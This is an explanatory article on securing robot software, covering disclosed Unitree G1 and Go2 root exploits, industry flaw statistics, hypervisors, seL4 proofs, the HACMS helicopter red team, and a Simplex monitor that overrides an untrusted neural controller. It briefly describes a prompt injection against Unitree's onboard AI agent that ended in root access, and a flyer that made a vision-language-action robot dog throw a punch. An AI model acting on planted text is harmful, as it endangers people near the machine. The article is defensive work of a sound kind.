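# Sandboxing and anomaly monitoring of AI, data-processing and network software on robots

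## The software inside a robot and how attackers have reached it

Sandboxing and anomaly monitoring are two defences for the software that runs a robot. A sandbox is any enforced limit on what a program can read, write, call or consume. An anomaly monitor is a program that checks a running robot against rules or a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when it finds a mismatch. Engineers use sandboxes to keep a break-in or crash in one program from spreading to others, and monitors to detect problems that the sandboxes don't stop.

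Most of the code on a modern robot does work other than controlling motors, such as decoding video, running AI models, joining Wi-Fi networks and exchanging messages with a phone app or a cloud service. Robots need sandboxing and anomaly monitoring because this code is large, much of it handles data from outside, and it often runs on the same computer as the code that keeps the machine upright. The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is a useful example because security researchers have published analyses of its software.

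### From a camera frame to the motors

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a security assessment of the G1, describes a depth camera that takes 30 colour images a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed image takes up about 6 megabytes, and a second of video about 190. A driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, copies each image into memory. The driver works under the control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory, processor time and devices to programs and enforces rules on what each program may use.

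The image next goes to a data processor, a program that decodes, filters or combines sensor data or files before other components use them. It might shrink the image, correct lens distortion or align the colours with the depth readings. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to an open-source robot-learning toolkit, gives example settings for a simulated G1 that specify images of only 640 by 480 pixels. Attackers have long targeted data processors because these programs parse complicated input and are often written in languages where one missing length check lets the input overwrite neighbouring memory.

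The cleaned-up frame then goes to an inference module, the software that runs a trained AI model on the robot and outputs detections, plans or motion commands. In many robots the output is a detection ("person, two metres ahead"), and a separate planner determines the robot's response. A vision-language-action model combines more of these steps, turning camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motion commands.

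ROS 2, the most widely used open-source robot software framework, lets these programs pass data to each other. Its programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named topics. For example, a camera node publishes frames on a topic, and any node that needs frames subscribes to it. ROS 2 commonly uses a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS) to match publishers with subscribers and deliver the messages. Unitree's software is compatible with ROS 2 and also sends its sensor data over DDS. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that this traffic was unencrypted, so anyone on the robot's local network could intercept data from the camera, microphones and laser scanner.

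The path ends at the control loop, a task that repeatedly reads the joint sensors, computes a correction and sends it to the motors at a fixed interval. If a walking robot runs this loop 500 times a second, each cycle must finish within two milliseconds, and the loop completes about 16 cycles between camera frames. Both latency (the time between an event and the response to it) and jitter (variation in the timing of a task that should run at a fixed interval) affect the loop. A robot can usually tolerate an image that arrives a little late, but a late balance correction can make it fall, so engineers worry about anything that shares a processor with the control loop.

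On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted 26 background services under one supervising program, on a computer with eight processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. One service, ai_sport, used about one and a half cores. *Cybersecurity of the Unitree G1*, an anonymous set of notes on the published research, identifies it as the program for walking and balance. Services for voice, video streaming, Bluetooth and an AI chatbot ran on the same processor.

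### From a remote command to the motors

When an owner pushes a virtual joystick in a phone app, the command enters the robot through its networking stack, which consists of the drivers, protocol code and services that carry its Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cloud and internal traffic. On the G1, part of this stack is a bridge that receives messages over WebRTC, a standard for sending live video and data between devices, and republishes them on DDS. A motion service then translates the request into a gait, which the control loop carries out.

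Developers can skip the app and write to DDS directly. *Current State*, one G1 user's working notes, records an attempt to do this with Unitree's developer kit. The requests went out on the topic for motion commands, but nothing happened because no program on the locomotion computer had subscribed to it. A topic is only a named channel, and any program that can reach it can issue commands on it unless someone adds a rule about who may write to it.

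Linux gives each program the rights of a user account, and most accounts can change only their own files. A program with access to root, the administrator account, can read any file, replace any other program and stop any service, including the ones that drive the robot's legs. An error in a chatbot normally affects only the chatbot, but one that leads to root access can affect the whole robot.

*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 89 studies on the security of humanoids, divides a humanoid into seven layers, from the physical body through sensing, data processing, middleware such as ROS 2, and decision-making, up to applications and the interface with people. It found that security problems recurred at the boundaries between layers on many machines, but only a few of the studies had followed an attack across more than one layer.

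### What a sandbox and a monitor each do

A chatbot service needs the microphone, the speaker, a folder for its own files and a connection to one or two internet addresses. A sandbox allows it to use those things and blocks everything else. The kernel or a layer beneath it must enforce these limits so that the chatbot cannot alter them. A container is a sandbox for processes that share one operating-system kernel with the rest of the machine. A partition has its own memory, and often its own processor cores and devices, and a layer beneath the operating system keeps it separate. Sandboxes can also limit resource use, so that a runaway image decoder cannot take processor time from the control loop.

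A sandbox can stop an attack without recognising it, because it blocks any action outside a permitted set. However, it does not block harmful actions within that set. If a planner is allowed to send walking commands, the sandbox lets through a command to walk down the stairs.

An anomaly monitor might raise an alarm because the chatbot has launched a program it doesn't normally start, the control loop is running late, or an arm is not where the last command should have put it. The monitor can also raise false alarms when something unusual but harmless happens, and it can miss a careful attack. An alarm protects people only if the robot or a person responds to it.

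### Three threats

How much sandboxing or anomaly monitoring helps depends on what has gone wrong. Security engineers usually have in mind an attacker who runs outside code in one of the robot's components. For example, the attacker might exploit a bug in the Bluetooth service to make the robot run instructions that its maker never installed. Sandboxes are designed for this case and limit what the attacker's code can reach from the compromised component.

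An attacker can also do harm with valid commands, without running any code of their own on the robot. IOActive (2026), a security company, tested an exoskeleton that accepted 177 Bluetooth commands, some of which controlled the motors, without a login and from up to 70 metres away. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) records that the researcher Andreas Makris, working from Germany, steered robot mowers in the United States and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge with one. Anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could open its control page without a password, steer it and trigger its emergency stop, and Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE knew of no fix (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). Sandboxing the program that receives such commands does little to stop these attacks,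 because that program's job is to pass on motion commands. The robot needs to check who sent the command or whether the motion is safe at that moment.

The harmful command can even originate inside the robot. In 2026, researchers from the security firm VicOne showed an audience in Taiwan a robot dog with a vision-language-action model. The dog made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and took a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that a researcher then held a flyer with enlarged words about combat readiness and detecting hostility in front of the woman's picture. The model ran again on the new image, and the dog threw a punch while running only the software its builders had installed.

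Finally, a model may make a mistake without any attacker being involved. It might miss a person behind a glass door, or plan a grip that crushes the object. Activant Capital's *Two ways to break a robot*, an investor's paper and so a weak source on engineering, gives Waymo's driverless cars as an example: a fleet of empty cars converged on a neighbourhood, and the company suspended operations in six US cities. A mistake and an attack can send the same bad command to the motors, and a monitor on the robot's motion may catch either. Unlike a model making mistakes, though, an intruder who knows the monitor's rules can try to stay just within them.

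An inference module can let in outside code as well as make bad decisions. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk on Unitree robots at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, describes a prompt injection (hostile text that an AI model treats as instructions) against the robots' built-in AI agent. The attack ended with the speakers' own code running as root.

### The Unitree record

Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote, and the attacks described below were carried out by researchers, not criminals. Many involve Unitree robots, partly because they are cheap enough for researchers to buy, as Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). Other makers' robots may be no more secure, only less studied.

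On 20 September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree had encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but all the robots used the same keys, which Makris had published in July, so a stranger within radio range could use the service as if they were the owner. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, text entered as Wi-Fi settings could run as commands. Those commands ran as root, so no barrier remained between Wi-Fi set-up and the rest of the robot.

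The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted the robot, but they warned that an infected robot could find others over Bluetooth and take them over without human help. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and by their account the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners in the meantime to switch Bluetooth off and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network, an external substitute for the boundary the robots lacked.

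The same month, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) reported in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that the G1 mixed sophisticated defences with serious holes. The shorter assessment, written with Makris and Finisterre, gives measurements of the data leaving the robot. During ten minutes of recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a status message to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each message was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the battery condition, the body's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services.

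Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot a covert surveillance node, which goes further than this evidence. They saw microphone and camera streams inside the robot, and software capable of sending video to a cloud service, but they state that their limited inspection could not confirm that these channels sent recordings out. They also report traffic of about 1 megabit per second to the main server, thousands of times more than a 4.5-kilobyte message every five minutes requires, and do not explain the difference. Even so, no rule that the owner could see or set governed which services could send data off the robot.

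*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), published in February, describes two flaws in the Go2 robot dog that Laflamme found with another researcher. Both involved a service that ran the owner's small programs as root. In one firmware version, the service accepted programs from DDS messages without verifying the sender. In a later version, Laflamme reached the same service by altering the ready-made action blocks stored in the phone app. The second flaw shows that securing one route into a service does little if the service still runs programs as root.

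Olivier Laflamme then spent about three months working on the G1 and on 27 August 2026 disclosed two separate ways to gain root access (CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640). Both affect the G1 EDU, the education model, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. They give an attacker root on what The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) identifies as the locomotion computer.

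The route through CVE-2026-76639 starts from a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point, as Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, notes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists three weaknesses along the way:

- The bridge from the network to DDS did not authenticate senders.
- A secret key, fixed in advance, lay in a file that every program on the robot could read.
- A file-upload function in a service named chat_go did not confine uploads to their proper folder.

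In the last step of the attack, another service, which runs scripts as root, ran an uploaded file. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) identifies chat_go as the G1's AI chatbot, and the upload function as its way of taking in "knowledge" documents. A year earlier, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had noticed chat_go holding a connection to an outside server with certificate checks switched off. The chatbot plays no part in walking, but its upload function, a convenience feature, became a step towards control of the legs. A sandbox that confined chat_go to its own folder should have blocked that step, though the unauthenticated bridge would have stayed open.

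In CVE-2026-76640, a nearby device could use Bluetooth to request an encrypted key from the robot without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in Unitree account without checking that the account owned the robot. With the decrypted key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up code and exploit a memory error there to gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates this route at 7.7 out of 10 for severity, against 8.7 for the one through chat_go. The vulnerability disclosed eleven months earlier, in 2025, also involved Wi-Fi set-up over Bluetooth, which still ran with root access.

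From there, according to Laflamme, an intruder could spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the onboard AI models, or turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. He also showed one G1 attacking another, but only with two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an infection would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree responded faster this time. It added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before the disclosure, and paid Laflamme a bounty. Since then, an attacker using the Bluetooth route has needed either an account tied to the target robot or a key obtained beforehand. It is less certain whether the firmware has been fixed. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that any version fixed either flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks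 the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it.

### Flaws across the industry

Unitree is one company, and a wider count appeared on 2 December 2026. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

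| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: exploitable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

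Only 8 of the 1,134 records describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware. Another 229 fall outside both groups and are presumably flaws that an attacker can use only after getting a program or an account onto the machine. An intruder inside a chatbot service already has that kind of access, so these flaws matter to anyone who relies on a sandbox to contain an intruder.

The group has a stake in robot security. Its description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers of its hacking village, and VicOne sells robot security. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* nevertheless calls the programme vendor-neutral. The percentages cover only flaws that someone found and published, and researchers with a laptop and an affordable robot will tend to find the ones they can reach by radio. The fix rate may understate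 the number of repairs, since a record without confirmed evidence of a fix may belong to a robot whose maker repaired the flaw quietly. However, the same analysis found confirmed fixes for 90 per cent of AI software records, so an owner has much less reason to expect a patch for a robot than for the AI software behind it.

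## The case for hard partitions beneath the operating system

An owner who cannot count on a patch needs a robot that stays safe even with unpatched flaws. Some engineers, many of them from aerospace and operating-system research, therefore plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has root access to Linux and controls every program running on it, including the inference module. They want the robot's own controller to keep control of the motors even then. If the G1's chatbot had run in its own partition, root access there would have given the intruder control of only that partition's copy of Linux and the messages it could send to the rest of the robot.

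Advocates of hard partitions distrust Linux mainly because of its size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines to conclude that such systems contain thousands of faults. Heiser has a stake in the argument because he helped create a rival kind of kernel. A robot also loads only part of the Linux code, since much of it supports hardware the robot doesn't have. But the part it does load is still too large for anyone to check completely, and old flaws keep turning up. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used an AI coding tool to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel.

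Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, extend this distrust to AI software. Neural networks usually run on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which depend on many outside libraries and whose developers did not follow the practices used for safety-critical code. The networks can also produce wrong outputs, with or without an attacker. Their outputs occasionally arrive late, because developers design AI frameworks and accelerators to be fast on average, not in every case. Nesti and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy from the start, rather than trying to verify it, and design the rest of the robot to tolerate its failures.

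Engineers who favor hard partitions consider containers inadequate because an attacker who takes over the shared Linux kernel takes over every container on the machine. A separate computer for the motors would satisfy them, and some robots have one, but it adds size, weight and power consumption that a small robot cannot always accommodate. Partitions offer much of the same separation on a single chip.

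### How a hypervisor divides a computer

A hypervisor is a small layer of software that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one computer into partitions. The type that Nesti and colleagues recommend runs directly on the hardware, with no ordinary operating system under it. Each partition has its own operating system, which works much as it would on a separate machine.

The processor enforces several privilege levels, with applications at the bottom, operating-system kernels above them and the hypervisor above the kernels. Certain instructions and settings work only at the hypervisor's level. An intruder with root access can make the Linux kernel do almost anything, but the kernel lacks the privilege to change the hypervisor's settings.

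When the robot starts, the hypervisor loads before any operating system and reads a configuration that the robot's engineers wrote. It assigns processor cores first. On a chip with four cores, for example, it might give three to a partition running Linux and the AI, and one to a partition for motor control. If the assignment is fixed, a runaway program in the AI partition can occupy all three of its cores without taking processor time from the fourth.

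The hypervisor then divides the memory using page tables. A page table converts the addresses a program uses into locations in memory. Linux keeps page tables for its programs and can edit them freely. On a partitioned machine, though, the processor looks up each address from Linux's tables again in a second-stage page table, which belongs to the hypervisor and can't be edited by Linux.

Suppose the AI partition has 2 gigabytes of memory and the motor partition has 256 megabytes. An intruder with root access in the AI partition could rewrite Linux's tables to try to reach the motor controller's memory. But the AI partition's second-stage table contains entries only for its own 2 gigabytes, so no address the intruder chooses leads to the motor controller's memory. When the processor finds no entry for an address, it blocks the access and passes control to the hypervisor.

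The same tables control which partition can operate which device. Software usually commands a device by writing to special addresses, so the hypervisor can reserve the motor interface for one partition by listing those addresses only in that partition's table. However, devices such as cameras and network cards can bypass the processor's page tables and copy data straight into memory, which is called direct memory access (DMA). An intruder could instruct a network card to write its next packet over the motor controller's code. To prevent this, many chips have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) between the devices and the memory. The hypervisor gives the IOMMU a table for each device, and the IOMMU blocks any transfer outside the memory of the partition that owns the device.

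Some parts of the chip are harder to divide. The cores usually share a cache, which holds recently used data, and a connection to main memory. A busy neural network can therefore slow down the motor partition without reading or changing any of its data. CLARE, the hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used, reduces this interference by dividing the cache and reserving memory bandwidth for each partition. A graphics processor is even harder to share between partitions.

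The partitions also have to communicate, since the AI's commands must reach the motors. Engineers typically set aside a small block of memory that one partition can write and the other can only read, with a second block for the opposite direction. An intruder in one partition can put any data into that partition's outgoing block, so the program that reads it must check what it receives.

### What a microkernel does differently

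A hypervisor often divides a machine into a few large pieces, each running a complete operating system, while a microkernel divides the operating system itself. The microkernel is very small and leaves drivers, file systems and network services to isolated programs that run without the kernel's privileges. In Linux, most drivers run inside the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a memory error in the Wi-Fi driver may gain control of the whole system. On a microkernel, the same exploit would give the attacker control of the driver but not of the kernel.

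The best-studied microkernel, seL4, is open source and has roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It has no file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and admits that for at least its first ten years, few engineers outside its creators' circle had the expertise to build a good system on it. Newer operating systems such as LionsOS now supply the missing services. The LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. But small size does not guarantee safety. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels.

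Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they do. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what the holder may do with it. seL4 has no equivalent of the root account in Linux. If a camera driver has no capability for the motor channel, it cannot refer to the channel, so it cannot write to it.

Programs can also cause harm by using up a shared resource. On seL4, a program must supply memory from its own share when the kernel creates something for it, such as a new thread, so it cannot use up another program's memory. A newer version of the kernel sets similar limits on processor time. Heiser gives the example of an Ethernet driver that may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. Even if a flood of network packets keeps the driver busy, the driver never gets more than a fifth of the processor, so a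 control loop on the same core still has time to finish.

Engineers can combine the two designs, because seL4 can also act as a hypervisor. It can run a copy of Linux in one partition, next to small programs written directly for seL4. Linux needs a helper program that imitates parts of a real machine, and seL4 runs a separate, unprivileged helper for each copy. A bug in a helper can crash its copy of Linux but not the other partitions. The Chinese car maker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, beginning with the ONVO L60.

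### What seL4's proofs cover and assume

Supporters of seL4 rely on it mainly because of its mathematical proofs. The central proof, finished in 2009 and checked by computer, shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its formal specification requires. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to cover 8,500 lines of code. On some processors, further tools prove that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

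A correct implementation would be little help if the specification allowed programs to interfere with each other, so the team also proved security properties of the specification. The most important one for a robot is integrity, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. It means that a program can never change data unless the access policy explicitly lets it. For example, a camera partition whose only right is to send messages to a planner can change its own memory, the planner's message buffer and whether the planner is waiting for a message. It cannot change anything else on the machine, even if an attacker has written every instruction it runs. A related proof shows that a program can never acquire more rights than the policy predicts. Other proofs show that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources (availability)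 or read another's data without permission (confidentiality).

These are statements about a mathematical model of the machine, and they depend on several assumptions. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* and Heiser list the main ones:

- The hardware works as its specification says, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
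- Devices that use DMA are absent or do not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel.
- The kernel runs on a single processor core.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long another program's work takes.

The assumptions about DMA and the single core matter most for robots. A robot's cameras and network hardware use DMA. seL4 can restrain them with an IOMMU, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes an IOMMU into account, so engineers have to get that part right without a proof. The single-core assumption matters because AI software usually needs several cores. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) describes how Collins Aerospace put its drone autonomy software, unmodified, into a Linux partition on seL4 and completed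 a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The software needed more than one core, and seL4's support for that was unfinished, so the team ran one part on seL4 and simulated two other applications elsewhere. Work on a verified version with a copy of the kernel on each core is in progress.

The proofs have also moved closer to robot hardware in other ways. The verified version for 64-bit Arm processors runs in hypervisor mode on the Jetson TX2, an older model in a family of Nvidia computers that many robot makers use. The last of the security proofs for this processor type, the confidentiality proof, was completed in the second half of 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. This work extended the proofs to the virtual processors that seL4 gives to guest systems such as Linux (talk abstract, seL4 Summit, 2026). The time limits on programs now have a correctness proof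 on RISC-V, another processor type, and the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

The bug record gives some idea of the proofs' value. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The foundation promotes seL4 and so has an interest in this record, but it also publishes the failures, all of which lie outside the proofs. A November 2025 release fixed a bug, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program crash the kernel in the unverified virtualisation mode for x86 processors (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025). The July 2026 release fixed a possible crash in cache handling on 32-bit Arm, which the proofs assume is correct (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). The next release fixed more faults in unverified code, including several that Anthropic had reported. A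 robot maker who wants the benefit of the proofs therefore has to use one of the verified versions and pay close attention to everything the proofs leave out.

### The helicopter experiment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the best-known test of these ideas in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests. Its flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft, while its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera.

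At the start of the programme, DARPA hired a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the original helicopter. According to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the team broke in within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving third-party software. From there they reached the flight computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. The original mission software was 87,000 lines of code running on ordinary Linux, with no internal barriers to stop them.

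Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They moved the existing software, including Linux, into a single partition on seL4. This added no security, since an intruder could still reach everything inside the partition, but it made the next steps possible.
2. They split the software into several partitions and gave them only the communication channels they needed. Communication with the ground station and camera-based navigation each got a separate copy of Linux.
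3. They rewrote the most important parts, including the code that handled communication and encryption, as small programs that ran directly on seL4. For much of this they used Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors.
4. They reviewed what an attacker could achieve from each remaining component. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities.

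Unlike a real attacker, the red team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* adds that the team's members sat in on design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* records that they spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter without success. The programme then gave them root access to the camera partition, as though they had already broken into its Linux system. They could run any code there but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter. The most they could do was send false data to the mission manager, the program that directed the flight plan, and it checked the data before using it.

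The team repeated the experiment in the air. In February 2017, the helicopter flew an autonomous route near Mesa, Arizona, with test pilots on board. In one attack, a compromised USB device of the kind maintenance crews plug in tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. The other attack started in the camera software and tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

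The experiment is unusually strong evidence because the attackers knew the design, had root access and still failed to cross the boundary, although most of the people who reported the results had worked on the programme or paid for it. In its final report, the red team found no failure of isolation in any of the verified components it had assessed. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which is more cautious than DARPA's statement that mathematics guaranteed the hackers would stay in their partition. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between the kernel's proofs and the security of the whole helicopter remained informal. At the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference, visitors could try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

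The result does not transfer directly to a robot with one computer. The Little Bird's flight controller ran on separate hardware under VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The experiment therefore tested whether an intruder could send commands across the mission computer, not whether a heavy AI workload would disturb a control loop on the same chip. The rules also excluded radio jamming and treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft.

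### An untrusted AI with a safe controller beside it

On the helicopter, the untrusted camera software had little influence over the flight. In many robots, though, the untrusted software is the AI that decides how to move, and its commands have to reach the motors. A partition can stop an intruder from reprogramming the motor controller, but the robot also needs a way to decide when to ignore the AI's commands.

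Nesti and colleagues address this with the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try out complex new controllers on critical machines without risking an accident. It combines a capable but untrusted controller (here, the AI), a simple, well-understood safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The safe controller takes over when the AI's output is not trusted. It may perform worse than the AI, or only bring the machine to a halt, but engineers can analyse its behaviour.

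The researchers built two machines on this plan. In both, the AI ran under Linux in one partition, while the monitor, the safe controller and the connection to the motors were in the other, along with the sensors the monitor needed. An intruder in the AI partition could therefore neither command the motors directly nor feed the monitor false readings. Three of the researchers are employees, shareholders or board members of Accelerat, which makes the CLARE hypervisor.

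The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a standard laboratory test for fast control. A motor swings a horizontal arm from side to side to keep a rod hinged to the arm's end balanced upright. Linux and the neural network ran on three of the chip's four processor cores, with 2 gigabytes of memory. The safe side ran a small real-time operating system called Erika3 on the fourth core, with 256 megabytes. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe side read the angles and passed them to Linux. The network computed a motor command and sent it back, and the safe side applied either that command or the safe controller's.

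The monitor cannot wait until the rod falls. It has to switch while the safe controller can still save the situation, so the researchers needed to know which positions and speeds the safe controller could recover from. They described the pendulum's condition with four numbers: the angles of the arm and the rod, measured from the balanced position, and the speed at which each was changing. Together these form a list, x. They then calculated a fixed four-by-four table of weights, P, which combines the four numbers into one:

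instability index = x'Px

Here x' is the same list written as a row instead of a column. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and still, and it rises as the angles and speeds grow. The researchers chose P so that every condition with an index below 1 was one from which the safe controller should be able to recover, while making this region as large as they could. The monitor then follows three rules:

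- While the AI is in control and the index is below 1, leave it in control.
- If the index reaches 1, switch to the safe controller.
- Return control to the AI only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why there are two thresholds. Suppose only the rod's angle mattered and the index reached 1 at a lean of 10 degrees. Because the index depends on the square of the angle, it would fall below 0.1 at about 3 degrees. The AI could let the rod lean by up to 10 degrees, but once the safe controller had taken over, that controller would have to bring the rod within about 3 degrees of vertical before the AI regained control. With a single threshold at 10 degrees, control might switch back and forth many times a second, which can itself make a machine unstable.

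The monitor checks that fresh commands keep arriving from Linux, so the safe side can respond if the AI partition crashes or runs late. It never examines the neural network itself. In the main demonstration, the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push. The network's response drove it towards instability, so the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back close to vertical before the network resumed control.

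As Nesti and colleagues implemented it, the rule checks only the pendulum's present condition, so one very bad command could in principle carry the rod from inside the safe region to a point beyond recovery before the next check. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the effect of each command before applying it. They left this out to save processing time, and because their safe region was a cautious estimate, well inside the true limits. They never saw the problem in their experiments. They also tested points along the edge of the region in simulation, varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5 per cent, and the safe controller never failed. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

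The team measured how long each step took over 10,000 samples, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Send the readings to the AI partition | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the AI's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Calculate the instability index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Decide which controller to use | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| End to end, including Linux and the neural network | 289 | 3,976 |

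The longest times for all the steps on the safe side add up to less than 13 microseconds. The complete trip through Linux was far less predictable, and its slowest run took almost 14 times as long as its fastest. The slowest reply arrived only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4,000-microsecond control period. The AI met its deadline in every sample, but a later run could still be slower than any measured. These figures support keeping the monitor and the safe controller out of Linux, where they would have faced the same delays.

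### The rover and the simulated attack

The second machine was an AgileX Scout Mini, a small wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. Each partition got two processor cores. The safe side controlled the motors and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while the AI side had the camera and the internet connection. A neural network chose the speed and direction using three distances that the safe side calculated from the lidar readings.

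A corridor with unexpected obstacles is hard to describe with an equation like the pendulum's, so the monitor instead used three distance zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. If anything entered the innermost zone, the safe controller stopped the rover, and a person had to give permission before the AI could drive again. The researchers checked the forward distances by commanding the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped without a collision. They made the side zones smaller than the same test would require, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused constant false stops.

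In the obstacle test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The safe side ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle, but the rover still needed some distance to brake.

To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the speed commands from the neural network, which raised the maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor reduced the speed as the rover neared the walls, on the bends and on the straight section. The rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

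Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be a proper cyber-attack. They changed the speed through a ROS 2 topic they had created for the purpose, and nobody tried to break out of the AI partition. The test shows that the monitor can restrain an AI that drives too fast, but it provides no evidence that the hypervisor would contain an intruder. HACMS provided that kind of evidence for a different system, with a different kernel and a separate flight computer. The zones also limit only speed and distance, so the monitor would accept a command to drive slowly into a room where the rover should not go.

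The rover's safe side also departed from the principle behind the design. It ran a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux with ROS 2 so that the researchers could use existing drivers for the lidar and motors. They removed its internet access and unnecessary services to give attackers fewer ways in, but the code guarding the motors still depended on a Linux kernel. The pendulum, with its small real-time system, came closer to what advocates of hard partitions want.

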